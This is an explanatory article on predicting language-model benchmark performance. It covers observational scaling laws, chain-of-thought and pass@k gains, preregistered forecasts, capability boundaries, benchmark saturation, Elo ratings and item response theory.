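Ruan and colleagues also compared the predicted gains of different families at the same training compute. Most families benefited similarly, but Phi, which was trained largely on synthetic text, started to benefit at much lower compute and then improved more slowly. DeepSeek-Coder, which was trained on program code, showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

The benchmark formulas let us calculate the gain for individual models. These are predicted accuracies:

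| Model | Training compute (10^22 FLOPs) | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.12 | 8% | 38% | 31 points |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 | 15% | 69% | 54 points |
| Pythia-12B | 2.2 | 3% | 6% | 2 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 1.6 | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| Llama-2 7B | 8.4 | 6% | 16% | 10 points |
| CodeLlama-7B | 10.6 | 5% | 11% | 6 points |

Phi-2 gains more than Llama-2 70B with less than 3% of the training compute. On the Llama-2 line, a model with Phi-2's compute would gain only 2 points. But between Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, P with reasoning rises by about 1.0 for each tenfold increase in compute, about half the Llama-2 rate of 2.04. Two models are too few to establish the slower rate.

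Training on code can make the gain appear at lower compute, but not always. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B gains 6 points where a Llama-2 model with the same compute would gain about 1. However, CodeLlama-7B gains less than Llama-2 7B, the model its developers started from, because its MMLU score fell so much. A researcher's conclusion about the scale a prompting technique needs could therefore depend heavily on which single model family they test.

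### A smaller gain on BIG-Bench Hard

Ruan and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought experiment on BIG-Bench Hard. They rescaled each task's accuracy so that 0% is chance level and 100% is all correct, and combined the results into one score.

At 84 × 10^21 FLOPs, the formulas predict a corrected score of 8% without reasoning and 13% with it. The predictions rise to 23% and 43% at 10 times that compute, and to 52% and 79% at 100 times. For Llama-2 70B, reasoning improves the score here as much as about five times the training compute would, compared with about 70 times on GSM8K. A large gain on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of an equally large gain on another.

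Training compute alone also predicted BIG-Bench Hard performance reasonably well, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that combining many tasks averages out much of the noise. Overall scores can still follow compute closely even when different families excel at different tasks. However, compute fitted the direct answers less tightly and did not predict Phi's unusually high scores. Capability scores are probably most worth the extra effort for a single task or an unusual family.

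### Predicting the gain from many attempts

Repeated sampling also runs a model several times on each question, but it counts a success if any of the attempts is right. This measure, called pass@k for k attempts, suits tasks where something can check the answers, such as code with tests. If p is the chance of solving a particular question in one attempt, then

pass@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

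The calculation has to treat each question separately. Suppose a test has one question with p = 0.50 and another with p = 0.01. In ten attempts, a model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 10% chance of solving the second, so pass@10 is 0.55. Using the average p of 0.255 for both would give 0.95.

Maia Polo and colleagues combined this formula with Sloth, which estimates a model's skills from its family, parameters and training tokens. They used existing results for ten models from the Llama 3 Instruct, Gemma and Pythia families on questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. They left out the largest model in each family and used the other seven to fit a logistic curve for each question that predicts the chance of solving it from a model's skills. Sloth then estimated the skills of the three omitted models, and the curves converted these estimates into p and pass@k.

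The predictions followed the actual results closely. As with Sloth's HumanEval forecast, they required no benchmark results from the large models. But seven models are very few for estimating a separate curve for each question, since with three skills each curve has four numbers to fit. Averaging over questions hides many of the resulting errors, so the method may predict the overall pass@k well and still be wrong about which questions a model will solve.

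In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) write a model's success rate on a question as p = σ(θ − z), where θ is the model's ability on that benchmark and z is the question's difficulty. For 12 models and 120 questions from four benchmarks, this requires 168 numbers (48 abilities and 120 difficulties) instead of 1,440 separate success rates. They estimated the difficulties from eight models and predicted pass@k for the other four, using 50 attempts per question from each of those four.

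Sharing difficulty estimates across models helps most with hard questions. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 50 attempts. An estimate based on those attempts alone would put pass@k at zero for every k, although the model would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Difficulties learned from other models can correct this. Truong and colleagues' predictions were more accurate than estimates from the 50 attempts alone for nearly every combination of model and benchmark, though they call the evidence preliminary. Their method needs attempts from the new model on the task itself, so it saves evaluation costs but doesn't forecast the performance of an untested model.

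Most other work on scaling repeated sampling fits a compute scaling law to one controlled series. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does this for GSM8K with the Pythia family alone, and explains that families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 lack enough intermediate checkpoints or don't disclose token counts for each model. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives one formula for pass@k on HumanEval in terms of training compute and the number of attempts. Observational methods could avoid the need for checkpoints but would still require sampling many models many times.

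### What changes when reasoning is trained in?

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first reasoning model. Developers typically train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their final answer is right. These models don't need eight worked examples to start reasoning. The 2024 curve for direct answers therefore describes a way of using models that has become less common, and the gap between the two curves compares options that most users no longer choose between.

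The nearest modern equivalent is to run the same model with its "thinking" mode on and off. The results vary widely:

- *AstroAlertBench* (2026) reports gains of 7 to 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model in sorting astronomical observations into five classes.
- In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20% to 41% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini rose from 15% to 22%.
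- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 30 pairs on factual questions. Thinking helped in 18 of them, and the average gain was only 2.3 points, with a range from −11.0 to +17.3.

GPT-5 gained more than GPT-5-mini, which resembles the rising part of the 2024 gap, but two models can't establish a trend. Among the 30 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points with thinking on, largely because it declined to answer more often, a problem the 2024 experiment didn't have. A curve fitted to such scores would mix changes in ability with changes in how often models decline to answer. None of these studies relates the gains to capability scores.

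*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) is the closest thing to a scaling law for reasoning training. Epoch AI fitted a curve from training compute to benchmark accuracy for OpenAI's GPT models, then estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Estimates for other mathematics and science tests, and for Anthropic's Claude models, were also around 10 times, but the range for Claude ran from 1 to 100.

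This figure is also in equivalent compute, but with GPT models as the reference family instead of Llama-2. It isn't directly comparable to the figure of about 70 for Llama-2 70B on GSM8K, because that baseline uses direct answers, while GPT-4o can already write out its reasoning. Epoch AI also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and had too few data points to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off suggested that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, so if the total is a factor of 10, each contributes a factor of about 3.

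Other research, mostly in controlled settings, uses a model's state before reasoning training to predict how well it will perform afterwards. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games, then on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss was a good predictor of performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more data improved faster. A model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

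A model's success over several attempts per question may predict its performance after reinforcement learning better than its accuracy on one attempt. Developers often fine-tune a model on written-out solutions before reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) covers Llama 3, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3 models and finds that accuracy after this fine-tuning can be a misleading predictor of accuracy after reinforcement learning. Loss on unseen reasoning examples was a better predictor, as was pass@k with large k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning also generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

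This makes sense if reinforcement learning partly teaches a model to do on the first attempt what it could already do occasionally. Two other results fit that explanation. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics by sampling more elaborately from the base model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that setting the first two tokens of a base model's response can make the model perform nearly as well as its reasoning-trained counterpart. A low direct score may therefore be a poor predictor of what a model could do after reasoning training, and it could be useful to add pass@k to the benchmarks used to compute capability scores.

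The benefit of post-training in general also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the capability boundary, the level that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given training compute. Base models were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on hard mathematics problems. That gap reflects every kind of post-training, so it doesn't show how much comes from reasoning.

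Repeating the 2024 experiment on reasoning models would require many model families whose thinking mode can be switched off, and the same limit on thinking length for all of them. Researchers would also have to collect the standard benchmark scores in the same mode for every model. If thinking were on for some models and off for others, the capability scores would already include different shares of the gain that the curves are supposed to predict.

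## Do the predictions hold for models released later?

The predictions have mostly held, but researchers have tested them mainly over a few months. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and found that they mostly worked on models collected by that September. Zhang and colleagues, who predict the best attainable score from training compute, found that their estimates held from one quarter to the next on four of six benchmarks. On mathematics, later models kept scoring above the estimate.

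### Why "stronger" is an easier test than "later"

The standard hold-out test in the 2024 paper divides models by training compute, not by date, so it uses some newer models to predict older ones. The 47 weaker models used for fitting include Qwen1.5-0.5B and Gemma 2B, both released in February 2024. The 30 stronger models used for testing include BLOOM, from 2022, and Llama 65B, from early 2023.

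Fitting the curve to weaker models and testing it on stronger ones from the same period is a fair way to check whether the curve continues upwards, but it can't show what happens when training recipes change, because both groups come from much the same mix of recipes. If developers start to train more on test-like tasks, for example, a curve fitted to today's models could overestimate how well next year's models perform.

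The analyst has also usually seen the test data, as Ruan and colleagues had when they chose the arithmetic cutoff and the number of components. Testing on models released afterward avoids this problem, because their results can't have influenced such choices.

A test on later models requires extrapolation only if those models are stronger than the ones used in the fit. The most demanding test therefore uses models that are both later and stronger.

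### The preregistered test

Ruan and colleagues published 11 formulas as preregistered predictions: four for the "emergent" tasks, two for agents, three for GSM8K and two for BIG-Bench Hard. They promised to report after four months how accurate the formulas were. By 1 September 2024 they had collected 20 newer base models from eight families, including Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2, DeepSeek-V2, Yi-1.5 and Jamba. The two agent formulas apply to chat models, so they couldn't be tested on these base models.

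Llama-3.1 405B was the most extreme case. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs.

That is more than 400 times the compute of Llama-2 7B, the usual limit for models in the fit, and nearly six times that of Llama-3 70B, which had the most compute in the original table.

The researchers report that the formulas for the four emergent tasks extrapolated accurately to the new models, including Llama-3.1 405B, but some of these predictions were much easier than others. The table shows how much Llama-2-equivalent compute a model needs to reach a given accuracy, according to the published formulas.

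| Task | Compute for 50% accuracy (FLOPs) | Compute for 90% accuracy (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0 × 10^23 | 9.9 × 10^23 |
| Word unscrambling | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Persian questions | 4.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Beyond about 10^24 FLOPs, the formulas predict accuracy above 90% on both arithmetic tasks. If a very strong new model can subtract and multiply, that is weak evidence for the formulas, because almost any rising curve would give the same prediction. The language tasks are a better test because their predicted accuracy rises sharply between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOPs, from 47% to 87% on word unscrambling and from 19% to 70% on Persian questions. The strongest new models should fall on this steep part of the curve, where an error in the slope would be noticeable.

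The formulas also gave reasonable forecasts for GSM8K with chain-of-thought, with and without self-consistency. The forecast for direct answers was, in the paper's words, "a bit off", but it followed the general trend and was more accurate than a forecast based on compute.

At least two things could explain the miss. The models used for fitting answered so few problems correctly without reasoning (about 6% for Llama-2 7B) that they gave little information about the curve's slope. Newer models may also have been trained on more mathematical word problems, which would raise their GSM8K scores above what the formula predicts from its seven benchmarks. The miss also carries over to the predicted gain from chain-of-thought.

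### New benchmarks, but new formulas

Ruan and colleagues also tried the method on three harder benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard: GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. They left out IFEval and MuSR because the available models showed too little ability on them, and MMLU-Pro because it would have been too easy to predict from the existing benchmarks. The method's forecasts for the larger models were again reasonable, and better than forecasts based on training compute.

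The researchers fitted new curves after the models had come out, so these weren't preregistered predictions. They did this even for BIG-Bench Hard, for which they had registered two formulas in May. The result shows that the method can work on harder tests, but not that a curve fitted in the past stays accurate.

The benchmarks were also so hard that the team had to include stronger models in the fit. The printed cutoffs are 16.8, 25.2 and 8.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, all below the usual 84 × 10^21. The exponent should probably be 22, which would make the cutoffs two times, three times and exactly the usual value. The creator of a hard benchmark may therefore have to wait for stronger models before a fit is possible.

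### How much can four months show?

The cutoff for new models came less than four months after the paper's release. Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Yi-1.5 were successors to families in the original data, so their recipes had probably changed only moderately. Jamba was more unusual because it combines a transformer with Mamba. The cutoff also came shortly before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

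The formulas may also have changed slightly after they were preregistered in May. In July 2024 the team fixed a minor problem that slightly changed its numerical results. Qwen2 was already out by then, so the Qwen2 test was strictly preregistered only if it used the original formulas. The changes were small, so this probably made little difference.

No one seems to have published a check of the same formulas on models released after September 2024. Such a check would take fairly little compute, because it requires no training. Someone would have to run newer base models on the standard benchmarks and on the tasks, then put the benchmark scores into the formulas.

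The preregistered test supports the assumption that models with the same benchmark scores perform similarly on a given task, even when their training recipes are somewhat newer. Even a successful check would not show how fast models will improve, because the formulas, unlike the agent forecasts for January 2026, start from a new model's benchmark scores.

### From average performance to a capability boundary

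Zhang and colleagues ask what a developer with a given amount of training compute can hope to achieve. Average scores understate this, because public leaderboards contain many weak post-trained models. The best score can overstate it, because it may come from a single unusual model. For example, a model with "Benchmaxx" in its name, built on Llama-3.2 1B, scored 0.83 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.48 on the hardest MATH problems, while the next-best scores from the same base model were 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues don't try to establish the cause, but note that such isolated results can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked test questions.

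The maximum also depends on how many fine-tuned models there are. If each fine-tuned model has an independent 2% chance of exceeding some score, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 10 models and 98% with 200. A popular base model would then appear to have more potential just because more people had fine-tuned it.

The capability boundary avoids both problems by using the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores at each level of compute. Compute means the base model's pretraining compute, so all models built on Llama-3 8B have the same value.

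Ordinary regression treats errors above and below the line equally, so its line falls near the average. Quantile regression weights them differently. For the 98th percentile, the penalty is 0.98 for each point a model scores above the line and 0.02 for each point it scores below. Statisticians call this penalty pinball loss.

An example with 100 models of the same compute shows why this leads to the 98th percentile. If 5 models are above the line, raising it slightly reduces their loss at a rate of 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 and increases the loss from the other 95 at a rate of 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the total loss falls. If only 2 are above it, both rates are 1.96 and the line stays where it is. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly smoothed version of this loss because it is easier for a computer to minimise.

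The boundary follows a logistic curve:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀ C)

Here y₀ is the lowest level, y₀ + L is the ceiling, the parameter a shifts the curve sideways, and β sets its steepness. Zhang and colleagues require β to be zero or more, so the boundary never falls as compute rises. The ceiling can be below 100%, which lets the curve level off where extra compute no longer helps. Unlike Sloth or the 2024 method, this formula has no term for family efficiency, so differences between recipes become part of the spread of scores below the boundary.

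With data from all periods, the estimated boundaries at 10^24 FLOPs are:

| Benchmark | Boundary |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.83 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.56 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 0.54 |
| MuSR | 0.54 |
| GPQA | 0.42 |

In a plain-language summary for the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as the best performance "reliably achievable" with a given amount of compute. That is too strong for a single attempt, because 98% of the models at that compute level scored at or below the boundary. The boundary is more useful as a target for a skilled team that can try several versions and keep the best. How hard it is to reach depends on who submitted models to the leaderboard, and many of them were hobbyists.

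### Fitting one quarter and testing the next

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, so they only tested predictions about three months ahead.

The main measure of success was coverage, the share of later models that score at or below the boundary. Coverage should be 98%, so if only 93% of later models score at or below it, the coverage error is −5 percentage points and the boundary is too low for the new period.

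Coverage errors stayed within 2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. On the hardest MATH problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more models than expected exceeded the boundary, especially in the earliest test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mathematics boundary advanced steadily, while most others were stable. In their released data, fewer than 1% of later models exceeded the boundary on each of the four stable tasks, compared with nearly 5% on mathematics.

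The "within 2%" result for the stable tasks is less impressive than it may sound, because a low coverage error rules out a boundary that is much too low but not one that is much too high. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the error on the high side can never be more than 2 points, however far the boundary is above the models.

Progress on mathematics may also have slowed towards the end. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the boundaries against parameter count instead of compute, the curves for MATH and IFEval rose at first and then tended to settle, so the size of the advance on mathematics may depend on how one measures scale.

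The four stable boundaries may not be typical. On the first version of the leaderboard, the boundaries for GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first two periods, so a forecaster has to check stability for each benchmark.

Many of the later models were also built on older base models. Llama-3 8B alone was the base for 156 models in the last quarter of 2024 and 197 in the first quarter of 2025. Predicting the capabilities of another fine-tuned version of a familiar base is easier than predicting those of a model with a new pretraining recipe. The number of models also overstates how varied the evidence about compute is, because only 26 base models had ten or more models built on them in any period.

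### How much does compute add?

Zhang and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a baseline that ignores compute and sets the same boundary for every model. They also tried two alternatives that are more flexible. One groups models by compute and sets a separate constant for each group, and the other is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend in more places. The table shows the average errors across all six tasks for the later periods.

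| Boundary | Coverage error (percentage points) | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every model | 3.6 | 0.0062 |
| Separate constant for each compute group | 2.8 | 0.0050 |
| Spline | 2.4 | 0.0049 |
| Logistic curve | 2.2 | 0.0049 |

Using compute reduces the coverage error from 3.6 to 2.2 points, but coverage error alone is a misleading measure of how much compute helps. A useless boundary of 100% for every model would always have a coverage error of 2 points, which is better than the logistic curve's 2.2.

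Pinball loss is a better guide because it penalises a boundary for being far above the models' scores. If the average score were 35%, a boundary of 100% would have a pinball loss of 0.02 × 0.65 = 0.013, more than twice that of the logistic curve. The logistic curve's loss is about 21% lower than that of the baseline that ignores compute. Compute clearly helps, but much of the boundary's accuracy comes from the general level of recent top scores.

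The logistic curve and the spline perform almost equally well, so there is little evidence that the exact S-shape matters. The logistic curve is still a sensible choice because it needs only four numbers. Some smoothness also seems useful, since the separate constants matched the period they were fitted to slightly better than the logistic curve did, but predicted the next period slightly worse.

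Zhang and colleagues also found that base models' scores often fall from one level of compute to the next, while the post-trained boundary rises more consistently. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts accuracy straight after pretraining. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the boundary, because a percentile of many descendants' scores is less noisy than one base model's score, and the fitted boundary is constrained never to fall.

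Compute was a less useful predictor for a smaller set of frontier models, many of them closed. Their scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but their scores on MATH and a mock mathematics competition did not.

### The tests stayed within familiar compute

To avoid extrapolation, Zhang and colleagues limited each quarterly test to later models whose compute fell within the range of the earlier period. The tests therefore show whether a boundary at, say, 10^24 FLOPs is still right three months later, but not whether the curve can predict models with ten times more compute than any in the fit.

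Forecasting from much weaker models can be much harder, even when the training recipe stays the same. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* used smaller and less-trained Pythia models to predict how often Pythia-12B would solve a problem. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of Pythia-12B's compute. With only weaker models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. The factor of 100 comes from one model family and one benchmark, so it isn't a general limit.

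The successful predictions for Llama-3.1 405B don't contradict this, because the forecasters already had its benchmark scores.

### Two thousand more models

The Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025. To extend the test, Zhang and colleagues used the leaderboard's procedure to evaluate about 2,400 additional open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. They call the dataset PROTEUS-2K. Most of the models have many "likes" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The team added some recent releases by hand, including OLMo-3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Nemotron models from NVIDIA.

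The exact number of models in the tests is unclear. Hugging Face lists the dataset at about 2,450 rows, but the paper's breakdown by base family adds up to 1,346.

Zhang and colleagues divided the models released after the leaderboard closed into those built on base models already on the leaderboard and those built on new ones. This matters because a new fine-tuned version of Llama-3 8B mainly tests progress in post-training, while a version of Qwen3 also tests a new pretraining recipe.

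The old boundaries remained above the best new scores on nearly every task. The main exceptions were again on the hardest MATH problems, where several models, apparently from the new families, clearly exceeded the boundary. The gains were mostly among models trained with high compute, and there was little sign of general improvement at lower compute. These results are the best evidence that the boundaries can last, since some of the new models came out up to a year after the leaderboard closed.

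There is less evidence on new families than the total of 1,346 models suggests. The new base models named in the published breakdown are Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3 3B, all of which are small. They account for 171 models, or about one in eight. Another 124 models are listed as "others", and some of these may also belong to new families.

Most boundaries held after a year of progress, partly because developers now train small models on far more text, which increases their training compute. Qwen3 4B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, slightly more than that of Llama-2 70B. A 4-billion-parameter model can therefore be much better than earlier models of the same size without exceeding the boundary for its compute.

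The boundaries may also have been too high for the new sample. A boundary meant to mark the top 2% should have about 20 of 1,000 new models above it. If far fewer exceed it, the boundary looks successful as an upper limit but overstates what the top 2% achieve. The leaderboard's procedure also predates reasoning models. If it limits their reasoning too much, their scores will understate what they can do, and the boundaries will seem to hold up better than they really do.

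### What does a failed prediction mean?

Forecasts based on benchmark scores can stay accurate when the capability boundary advances, so an advance is no reason to distrust them. Suppose a new training recipe makes every model as capable as an older model trained with three times the compute. Benchmark scores and task performance rise together, so an observational scaling law based on capability scores still predicts correctly. The capability boundary fails because it predicts the old level of performance for the same compute.

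| Method | What the forecaster sees | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Observational scaling law | Most new models do worse on the task than predicted | Contamination or test practice has raised benchmark scores without helping on the task |
| Observational scaling law | Most new models do better than predicted | Developers have begun to train on the task, or the benchmarks miss an ability that has improved |
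| Observational scaling law | Only one family misses | Something about that family's recipe |
| Capability boundary | Well over 2% of new models exceed it | Recipes have improved, questions have leaked, or stronger families have joined the sample |
| Capability boundary | Almost no new models come near it | The boundary is too high, or the new sample is weaker |

An observational scaling law predicts a score for each model, so a single model can reveal a problem with it. If the law predicts 80% and the model scores 30%, either the law doesn't suit that model or one of the measurements is wrong. A single model scoring above the capability boundary is little evidence against the boundary, since 2% of models are expected to score above it.

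A forecaster can test a boundary by counting the models above it. If the boundary is right, six or more of 100 independent models will be above it only about 1.5% of the time. Finding none above it is much less informative, because that happens 13% of the time even with a correct boundary. But models with the same base aren't independent. Six strong models from six different bases are better evidence that the whole field has improved than six strong versions of one new base model, which may reflect a single improvement in pretraining.

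When a prediction fails, the forecaster can refit the boundary to the latest period, but this won't explain why the prediction failed. The boundary for mathematics has repeatedly been too low, so it is safer to treat an old estimate as a minimum for what leading developers can achieve than as a limit. A developer who treated it as a limit might plan for more training compute than the target score requires.

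## What happens when benchmarks saturate or a forecast goes beyond the best models?

When a benchmark saturates, the best models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer show which is most capable. Forecasts beyond the best models often concern tasks so hard that today's models score near zero. In both cases, the logistic curve relating capability to score is nearly flat, so differences in capability barely change the score.

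### Why very high and very low scores carry little information

Ho and colleagues write a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

With α set to 1, the table shows standard errors, which measure the typical random error from using a limited number of questions. The test has 500 questions, all equally difficult except in the last column, where their difficulties are spread evenly from D − 6 to D + 6.

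| C − D | Expected score | Error in score (points) | Error in estimated capability | Same error with spread difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Two extra units of capability add 38 points to a score of 50%, 10 points to a score of 88%, and less than 2 points to a score of 98%. The random error in the score also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than these gains do. A test would therefore need about 25 times as many questions to estimate capability as precisely at a score of 99% or 1% as at 50%.

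*A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off in the last column. A benchmark whose questions vary in difficulty measures a wider range of models than one whose questions are similarly difficult, but less precisely. Its curve is also shallower (a smaller α), so it takes longer to saturate.

### Question errors hide the true ceiling

The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. Some benchmarks have high error rates, which Ho and colleagues note put a lower limit on the best possible score. If that limit is u, the curve becomes u × σ(α(C − D)). This table shows how far a model's capability is above the benchmark's difficulty, again with α = 1:

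| Assumed ceiling | Model scoring 50% | Model scoring 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.94 |
| 98% | 0.04 | 3.46 |
| 96% | 0.08 | 4.55 |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 96% hardly changes the estimate for the weaker model, but it raises the estimate for the stronger one by 1.6 units, as much as the difference between scores of 50% and 83%. Usually nobody knows the exact share of faulty questions, so estimates of a model's capability become very uncertain as its score approaches the ceiling.

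A score above the true ceiling doesn't indicate greater capability. To get one, a model has to give the same wrong answers as the answer key, by luck or because the answers were in its training data.

### PC-1 has a ceiling too

Combining benchmarks of different difficulty lets PC-1 separate models across five orders of magnitude of scale in the data that Ruan and colleagues collected. But Pimpale and colleagues object that PC-1 saturates once all its benchmarks do. It has a maximum because it is a weighted sum of scores that can't exceed 100%. GPT-4 already averaged about 86% on the seven benchmarks used to predict agent performance, if we again assume a GSM8K score of 0.92. It scored 59% on TruthfulQA, which accounts for more than two fifths of the points it could still gain. With equal weights, a better model could therefore gain more from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat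 popular falsehoods, than from any other single benchmark.

The claim about five orders of magnitude therefore covers models from 2024 and earlier, and PC-1 may not separate models across the next five orders. Adding harder benchmarks extends PC-1's range but changes its loadings, and researchers have to run the old models on the new benchmarks before they can compare old and new scores.

### Is Elo a better scale?

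Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers, have no maximum. The formula for a model's chance of winning is the same logistic curve, with the opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. A model rated 800 points above its opponent should win 99% of votes, so further votes reveal little, as with a benchmark that is too easy. Votes between models with similar ratings are more informative, and new strong models can serve as opponents as they are released.

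The disadvantage of Elo is that a rating has meaning only within the pool of models that produced it. Adding 100 points to every rating would leave all the predicted chances of winning unchanged. Pimpale and colleagues therefore recommend reading an Elo forecast as describing how good a model with that rating would be relative to today's models.

Elo ratings are also limited by what voters can judge. If voters can't tell which of two long proofs is correct, the model that is better at mathematics will win only about half the votes on those questions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader point that Elo differences describe the chances of beating other models and don't measure how much more capable one model is than another.

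In the back-test by Pimpale and colleagues, predicting benchmark scores from release dates through Elo gave an error of 0.095, slightly worse than the 0.082 through PC-1. Predicting them from training compute gave errors of 0.197 through Elo and 0.105 through PC-1. Elo seems a reasonable substitute when the forecaster starts from dates and PC-1 is near its ceiling, but these results come from very few frontier models.

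### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks can also serve as the opponents, so no voters are needed. This is the idea behind item response theory, a family of statistical models. Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* describes them as linking traits that nobody can observe directly to people's answers on a test. The models place a person's trait and the difficulty of the questions on the same scale. Ho and colleagues do this with language models in place of people and whole benchmarks in place of questions.

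Suppose no benchmark covers all three of these models:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 90% | 10% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and both slopes to 1, Model A's score of 50% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of 0. Model B scores 90% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2.2. It scores 10% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2.2 units higher than B's capability, or 4.4. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 4.4. We can now predict that A would score about 1% on the hard benchmark and C about 99% on the easy one.

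The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B had scored 95% on the easy benchmark, C's estimated capability would rise by 0.75, even though C had not changed. B might also be unusually good at the kind of task in the hard benchmark, which would make that benchmark look easier than it is and make C look too weak. With many shared models, such errors partly cancel out.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, whereas the 2024 table used for PCA was more than 99% complete. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks and set the difficulty of Winogrande to 0. The fit does not use release dates or compute.

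The fitted curves explained an average of 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the curves fit the data, not how well they predict new models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of these estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and has no maximum. By June 2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks. The index leaves out Elo-style tests because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

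In the original analysis, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This yearly rise is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Extending this linear trend gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

To make this figure easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related capability to time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given success rate. The relationship was close (R² = 0.85), and under it the 2028 forecast corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

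Time horizon grows exponentially with capability, so small differences in predicted capability change the predicted time horizon a lot. The paper gives the expected three-year capability gain as 1.65 units in one place and 1.8 in another, and this difference changes the time horizon by a factor of 1.7.

The trend has also changed speed before. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. On the full data, they found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024. This result isn't strong evidence by itself, since their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

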